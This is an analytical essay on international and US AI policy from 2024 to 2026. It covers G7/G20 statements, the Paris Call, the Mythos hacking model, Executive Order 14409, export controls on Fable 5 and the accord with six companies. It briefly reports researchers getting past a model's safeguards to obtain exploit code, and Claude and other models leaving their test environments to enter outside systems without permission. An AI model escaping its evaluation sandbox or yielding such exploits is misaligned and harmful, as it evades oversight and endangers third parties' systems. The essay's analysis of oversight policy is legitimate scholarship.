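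Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the bluntest reason on 7 December, when he told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. He also said it was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The EU has passed such a law and companies still sell there, but it has more than six times Britain's population, so a company would lose much more by leaving.

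Britain could lose access to American AI models if companies decided that its rules weren't worth the trouble, or if Washington stopped them from selling. Washington showed that the second was possible in June 2026, when it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Star notes that the ban affected close allies as well as rivals. The United States wanted to keep hacking tools from adversaries, and the ban had nothing to do with British legislation. Still, every government that relied on those models learned that it could lose them at short notice.

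Reynolds's argument is about dependence, so it would apply to almost any country without a leading AI company of its own, whichever party governed it and whether or not anyone in Washington made a threat. It may not explain why Labour put off its bill in 2024 and 2025, when ministers mostly talked about growth.

### Canada, Japan and South Korea

Canada's proposed AI law, introduced in 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy, failed as a by-product of domestic politics. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills. His successor, Mark Carney, didn't revive the AI law in 2025, so it had probably lost support before the suspension.

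Canada is also a good test of whether American coercion explains the changes. It sends most of its exports to the United States, and Trump had talked of annexing it, so it had more to fear from American pressure than almost any other country. Yet in 2026 Carney moved away from the American position. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that, before a G20 meeting in September, Canada signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. In November Carney called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). Trump's threats may even have made defiance popular with Canadian voters.

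Japan hardly changed. In May 2025 it passed a law to promote the development and use of AI, with no penalties for companies. Japan had preferred voluntary rules all along, including in the Hiroshima code of conduct that it led the G7 to adopt in 2023. It had never imposed legal duties on developers, so the law is hard to count as part of the retreat.

South Korea's National Assembly, by contrast, passed a general law on AI in December 2024, between Trump's election and his inauguration. The law took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and companies must label some AI-made content. The fines are small, and the government promised not to impose them at first. Kraus quotes commentators who found the law "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's.

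Even so, South Korea introduced legal duties on frontier models while the United States was losing its own. It relies on American troops for its defence and on trade with the United States for much of its income, so its law is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the coercion argument. Like France, it also had national AI companies to protect. A government in that position can evidently still legislate if it keeps the burden on companies light.

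### Kraus's ranking and the dates

Kraus ranked the Trump administration's influence above geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's successes, but he didn't explain how he weighed the four. If American influence was the main cause, most of the changes should have come after Trump won the election or took office.

| Date | Event | Trump's position |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules for general-purpose models | Out of office |
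| September 2024 | Draghi criticises the burden of EU digital rules | Candidate |
| December 2024 | South Korea passes an AI law | President-elect |
| January 2025 | Canada's AI bill dies, and Britain publishes its plan for AI and growth | President-elect |
| February 2025 | Paris summit, withdrawal of the EU liability directive, new name for the British institute | President |
| June 2025 | G7 leaders leave out "safety" | President |
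| July 2025 | British ministers offer their institute no statutory powers | President |
| November 2025 | European Commission proposes to delay rules on high-risk uses | President |

The timing only partly supports Kraus. The most visible changes mostly came after January 2025, but France and Draghi had already argued for lighter rules, and the Paris summit, the liability decision and Britain's turn towards growth all had origins in 2024. Kraus himself says that the administration "cannot singlehandedly explain" the shift.

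His ranking works best for joint statements. G7 leaders publish what all of them can accept, so one government can keep a word out even if the other six still want it. The 2025 statement is therefore much better evidence of the US government's position than of Japan's or Italy's. Kraus also suggests that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump avoided raising policies he disliked, which would have had the same effect without any argument.

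The United States had also been one of the main sponsors of the earlier promises. Under Biden, it introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported. It was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and it held talks with China in Geneva. When Trump took over, several of these efforts faded or lost priority. International commitments could weaken without other governments being threatened or changing their minds, because their most powerful partner had stopped working on them.

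Kraus's other causes seem to have mattered more for domestic laws, which no foreign government can veto. Ipsos polls found that optimism about AI products rose by ten percentage points in both France and Germany between 2022 and 2024. In 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Ministers in Paris, London and Ottawa could conclude from those figures, without prompting from Vance, that strict rules would leave their countries further behind.

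These causes are also harder to separate than a ranking suggests, because industry pressure, AI's success and competition between countries all contributed to France's change of course in 2023. Trump's return then gave governments that already wanted lighter rules a convenient time to pursue them, with less criticism from abroad.

### The international meetings of 2026

Many other governments spoke out in 2026 even though the United States kept up its pressure on them. If American influence had been holding them back, they would probably have stayed quiet while that pressure continued.

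India hosted the next AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries. This time the United States and Britain signed the closing declaration, along with more than 80 other countries. The declaration was voluntary and imposed no safety duties on developers, so the Trump administration gave up little by signing it. In May the G7's digital ministers, meeting in Paris, still described digital technologies as "a driver of innovation and prosperity" (G7).

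The United States then tried to get other countries to adopt its approach. It held the G20 presidency, and before a September ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said it would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, planned to urge countries to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to prepared remarks that GDN Online quoted. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang took part in the meeting.

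The ministers, including those from China and Russia, agreed unanimously on 2 September. G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes what Kratsios wanted on novel considerations. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where they can, and consider what they lose when people adopt a technology late. The text never uses the word "safety". It doesn't mention AI either, since it covers emerging technologies in general. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, hailed "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

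But the Americans didn't get everything they wanted. The Star reported that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text has no such clause. It leaves governments free to develop their own policies and apply the principles "in a flexible manner". In a longer statement from the same meeting, ministers wrote that they would build their "own sovereign policy frameworks" (G20). Evidently, either someone objected to such a clause or the American hosts decided that unanimity mattered more.

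Before the meeting, Stan argued that such wording matters even though nobody can enforce it, because national governments later cite it when they act at home. That may happen, but the EU endorsed the principles a month after it gained the power to fine AI companies, and it showed no sign of giving up that power. After the meeting, Virkkunen said governments would have to work together on new threats, including recent attacks by rogue AI models.

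The G20's leaders have not yet decided whether to adopt the principles. They meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). If they adopt the principles unchanged, that will show the United States can still win broad agreement on general language, as it did in September. A new clause against AI regulators would be much stronger evidence of American influence.

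Less than three weeks after the North Carolina meeting, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with von der Leyen, issued a very different text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and verify that countries follow them. Germany, Canada, Australia and Türkiye signed, although all four belong to the G20.

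The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since a minister could argue that frontier models raise the kind of novel problem for which the Carolina Principles allow new rules. But several governments signed a text that Washington had just argued against. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes that France, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, the United States and China were missing at the launch, but that a missing signature doesn't prove opposition.

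France, at least, was already changing course. In July it had announced a partnership with Germany on AI safety and development (MLex, *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced*, 2026). On 9 November Macron, who had used the 2025 summit to promote France to investors, hosted a meeting in Paris on the dangers of frontier models. He spoke of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

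France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain were the first countries to sign the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). By the next day Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined them, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the discussion, but the United States didn't sign. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either.

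The Paris Call covers many of the dangers that the 2025 declaration left out. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and whether people could lose control of them. They also agreed to publish findings that aren't sensitive and to give whistleblowers a safe way to report concerns. Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, promised to have ways to shut down their models, even during training. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the call was too weak. It contains no common limits on risk, and developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate".

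When Britain refused to sign the February 2025 declaration, its spokesperson said the text was too weak on national security, but sceptics could reasonably suspect that Britain was following the United States. In November 2026 Britain signed a declaration that dealt with security at length, even though the United States wouldn't sign it. This supports the reason Britain gave in 2025, although by 2026 it had a different prime minister and models had become much more capable.

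This recovery is mostly in wording and in the range of harms that governments discuss. Legal obligations have changed little outside the EU and South Korea. Leaders can sign a declaration without risking their countries' access to American models, but Reynolds evidently thinks that Britain would risk its access by passing a law.

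## Alarm about dangerous models as a third explanation

Competition and politics explain policy by what companies, rival states and voters want from a government. A third explanation is that governments respond to alarm about the models themselves, making safety commitments while a danger is vivid and letting them weaken after a quiet period. On this account, ChatGPT frightened governments into the promises of 2023, they retreated because nothing terrible happened, and the United States resumed testing in 2026 because a new model scared its officials.

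Explaining commitments by alarm easily becomes circular. If we infer from each new commitment that officials were alarmed, alarm will explain every commitment. We need evidence of alarm that is separate from the policy and came before it, such as an emergency meeting or an accident.

### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs described the general pattern in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, about the sudden public concern over pollution. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

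1. Experts worry about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes from the second stage often survive and keep working.

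The alarm of 2023 fits the second stage well. By 2024 some politicians had reached the third, including the members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047. Polls in France and Germany showed growing optimism about AI products.

Fading alarm fits the dates less well. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, companies made their Seoul pledges that May, and South Korea passed an AI law in December. These could be delayed effects of the earlier alarm, since laws take time. But fading alarm can't explain why American policy changed on 20 January 2025 rather than six months earlier or later. It better explains why so few people objected when Trump repealed Biden's order or when Vance dismissed safety in Paris. It probably helped make the retreat possible.

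The last stage of Downs's cycle has matched events best. The British and American institutes were created in response to the alarm of 2023 and were still testing models when the next alarm began.

### Mythos and the White House in April and May 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test because so much else stayed the same. Trump was still president, Republicans still controlled Congress, and the administration still wanted to beat China. If either the party in power or the rivalry with China alone determined American policy, the policy should have stayed the same too.

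In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams give the fullest account of the next two months in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. According to Anthropic, a user could direct Mythos to find and exploit flaws still unknown to a program's makers ("zero-day" vulnerabilities) in every major operating system and web browser. It could also combine several flaws into one attack. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mainly for defence, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon had a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5 Cyber, and its own list of partners.

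Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss what Mythos could do to their industry. The meeting is independent evidence for this explanation, because neither man had campaigned for AI safety and they acted before the administration had a new policy to defend. But federal agencies were also scrambling to get Mythos for their own use.

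On 30 June, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the government for the previous ten weeks on the approach behind Trump's new order. This suggests that the policy began around 21 April, in the same month as the Mythos announcement.

In May the Commerce Department's testing centre extended its agreements to three more developers. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The administration also seemed to be considering making companies share their models before release. Both ideas went well beyond the reporting duties Biden had imposed on companies. Technology companies and other parts of the White House objected, and by late May the draft order provided only for voluntary sharing.

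Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, at a ceremony with the heads of leading AI companies. He rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", presumably the American lead over China.

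Trump's stated reason supports the explanation that state rivalry held the government back. Sacks's part in the decision suggests that investors in his coalition had influence, and Mehta and Williams also mention opposition from technology executives, which fits market competition. A single decision can't show how much each of these mattered, because all three groups wanted the same thing. It does show that the administration included both people who feared the models and people who feared regulation, so which party was in power didn't settle the question in advance.

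### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The longest section of the published text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems. Agencies were to protect military and civilian networks, help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, and set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Trump also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

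The section on frontier models is short. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design an arrangement with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that standard. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
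3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get early access.

A developer can decline at every step. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered the government three days would still meet the terms. The period also ends when trusted partners get the model. The order sets no interval between that date and public release, which could come the next day or several months later.

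Trump's order covers only hacking, a much narrower range of dangers than Biden's order covered. Its threshold depends on what a model can do, which is a better measure of danger than training compute. But the test is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether a model should have qualified.

Trump gave the job to other agencies rather than the testing centre. Those lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through the head of the centre's parent agency.

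According to Mehta and Williams, a leaked draft was much the same but would have given the government 90 days of access. They think the 30-day period was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials who shared the industry's fear of regulation. Cutting the voluntary period by 60 days had little legal effect, but companies learned from it how long they might have to wait.

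Trump wrote that nothing in this section of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't use the section as a legal basis for licensing. But the clause doesn't take away powers that Congress had given them in other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

### Releases the government held back

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for vetted partners. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off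 for everyone.

Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that less capable ones could find the same flaws and that all eight it tried could produce the same code.

If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew two products because of something people could already do with models on the market. Measuring the danger would have meant comparing Fable 5 with its competitors first, and a frightened government might well have acted before doing so. This supports the alarm explanation, but Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the report, and the government hasn't published its own evidence. Officials also don't seem to have thought through the consequences, since the NSA had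 been using Mythos and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) lists the agency among the organisations that the order affected.

On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after a 19-day absence.

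As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo quoted in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026).

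About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Staff at the testing centre then examined it while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the companies did.

The White House denied that it had cleared the launch. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies decide when to release their models. But a week earlier, GovConWire reported, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request.

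So the government delayed a release in practice. OpenAI had a legal right to refuse, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight. The delay didn't follow the steps in the June order, because the framework wasn't ready and OpenAI's wait came between release to trusted partners and release to the public, for which the order sets no period.

In July, anonymous sources told CNBC that the government had begun deciding which organisations could join the two companies' early-access programmes. The White House still called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

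### Was Anthropic a special case?

Another possible explanation for the June letter is the government's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to relax its limits on some military uses of its models, and in February the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic called this retaliation, and in March a judge blocked parts of the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports speculation that the export letter was another way of targeting the company.

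OpenAI's treatment is the best evidence against hostility as the explanation. OpenAI had no public quarrel with the Pentagon like Anthropic's, yet officials restricted its model two weeks after Anthropic's. Axios' source said they did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" ability, and that officials treated models of that calibre this way. But OpenAI received a request and some warning, while Anthropic received an order that took effect at once. Hostility may explain that difference, even if fear of the models explains why officials restricted both companies.

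The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The government ended the controls within three weeks, but other companies now know that it is willing to claim this power.

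### The agent incidents and the September accord

The next alarm was about models acting on their own. During the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet during an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Biden had listed escape from human control among the dangers in his 2023 order, when it was mostly a theoretical concern.

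Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, close to their deadline. The June order covers only hacking ability, so it may not cover an agent that leaves its test environment. CBS News reported in September that the White House had not made the framework public, so outsiders could not check whether it covers such cases.

On 29 September Trump brought AI executives to the White House. He signed the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" in official usage, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presented as the start of a new era. He and six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, also signed an accord on safety. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

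- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure it doesn't hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

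The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and the outside auditor and board committee would be real additions if companies took them seriously. But it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

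Biden had obtained similar promises in July 2023 from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the accord's six signatories. Three months later he added legal duties. Trump's first step was to create a Super Intelligence Force to put the accord into practice. CBS News covered the force in early October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards.

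### The testing centre loses some independence

In April, just as Mythos appeared, the new director of the government's main technical testing centre lost the job within days of getting it. The next director resigned after a few months. An Associated Press report of 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), found that the centre still had no permanent leader, its budget hadn't grown, and it had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer published reports on models.

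Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan to transfer three senior officials, who would answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce Department official said that six months earlier, which would also have been in April, Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the centre.

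Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and softened findings would be hard to notice without published reports.

The centre's troubles don't fit the simplest version of the alarm explanation. A government worried about dangerous models had a body for testing them, but left it without a permanent director or more money. Downs's cycle allows for this, because attention often goes to new announcements. In 2026 officials announced an executive order, an accord, a Force and two new words for AI.

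### A real reversal or little change?

Mehta and Williams at CSIS thought the June order changed very little. Most major developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, so Trump had mainly extended that practice to more agencies. They doubted that companies would change their behavior, and read the delay and the softer text as signs of how much influence technology executives had.

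They published this within days of the order, before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and the evidence looked different by the end of June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that Washington was starting to treat the most advanced models as products that need government review before wide release. Just Security called the letter a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Lutnick's department had rejected Biden's export rule as too burdensome, but it had now applied a stricter one to a single company without public notice.

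Mehta and Williams were right about the order but concluded too quickly that practice wouldn't change. For about a month, officials had more influence over model releases than anyone in Biden's government ever had. But they relied on a disputed export power, private requests and phone calls, so little of that influence has to last. Brad Carson, the head of Public First, told CNN that the government had "an ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless approach", but agreed that it should be able to recall dangerous models.

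By the autumn their interpretation looked more plausible again, because no new statute or permanent duty had followed. The centre had more agreements and earlier access to models than in 2025, but it had no more money and published less. The accord covered a wide range of harms but was not binding.

In June the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) placed the new order in a list that began with the repeal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The administration was clearly unwilling to present its return to testing as a change of mind. Officials' actions changed more than their wording in this case, which is a reason to look at both.

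### What party and rivalry can't explain

Neither the party in power nor the rivalry with China changed between 2025 and 2026 in a way that would obviously favour testing. Chinese companies were catching up, and their open models were beginning to show similar hacking abilities, as Nextgov noted. If rivalry between states drove policy, this should have led to even less caution.

The comparison is imperfect because the midterm elections were also approaching and voters wanted more regulation. But a government that tested models to please voters would have advertised the tests. Trump signed the June order in private, officials kept the framework secret, and the White House denied having approved GPT-5.6. Only the accord looks like an appeal to voters, since Trump signed it on camera five weeks before the election.

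Alarm fits the timing much better, but it is a poor guide to how strong each response was.

| What caused alarm | What the government did | Could a company legally refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Emergency meeting, then a voluntary order | Yes |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5, June | Required an export licence | No |
| GPT-5.6's hacking ability, June | Asked for a limited release | Yes |
| Agents entering outside systems, summer | Signed an accord with six companies | Yes |

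More alarm did not always produce a stronger response. The toughest of the four measures came in June, after a report about a single way around one model's safeguards. The accord was less strict, even though it followed the summer's incidents, which Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* also reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

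Party politics and international rivalry help explain the difference. Trump had told the country that Biden's rules nearly paralysed the industry, so he could hardly ask Congress for similar rules without admitting he had been wrong. He also cancelled the May signing to protect the American lead. An export licence avoided both difficulties because it applied to foreigners and looked like a measure against adversaries, even though Americans lost access too. Company pressure also played a part in May, and the evidence isn't good enough to say which constraint mattered most.

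Nobody can observe what the same government would have done without Mythos. Hassett, a senior adviser to a Republican president, suggested licensing within weeks of seeing the danger, which gives some idea of what the government might have done without the constraints. Alarm was enough to get strict rules proposed in Washington, but not to get them adopted.

### Security policy or a return to safety?

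Someone could accept all this and still deny that the United States returned to its safety commitments. On this reading, Mythos was a weapon that the government wanted to keep from its enemies and use itself. Officials responded as they would to a new missile, and were no more interested in AI safety than before.

The two readings predict different government behavior. A government that wants security will test for hacking, keep the results secret and give its own agencies the first chance to use a model. A government that wants safety will care about accidents and loss of control as well as hacking, publish what it can for others to check, and welcome competent testers from allied countries.

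Most of the evidence from before September favours the security reading. The June order covers only hacking, the test is classified and the NSA applies it. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it had made sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain's institute is one of the few bodies able to find faults that the Americans miss, so a government concerned mainly with safety would have wanted its help early. The request makes sense as a security measure, because every extra tester is another place a model could leak from.

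Some evidence points the other way. When officials restricted GPT-5.6, they kept it from ordinary Americans as well as foreigners, and asked whether the company's safeguards were good enough. The Commerce Department's researchers also tested Fable 5's safeguards. Checking a model's safeguards is ordinary safety work, even when the danger is hacking.

The choice also depends partly on how safety is defined. Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration both treated cyberattacks as a safety problem. By that standard, the United States did return to safety in 2026, but only to a small part of what it had promised in 2023. Its renewed commitment on loss of control is weaker still. The accord is the clearest federal text on models that act against their developers' intentions, but the administration hasn't explained how it will check whether the companies are complying.
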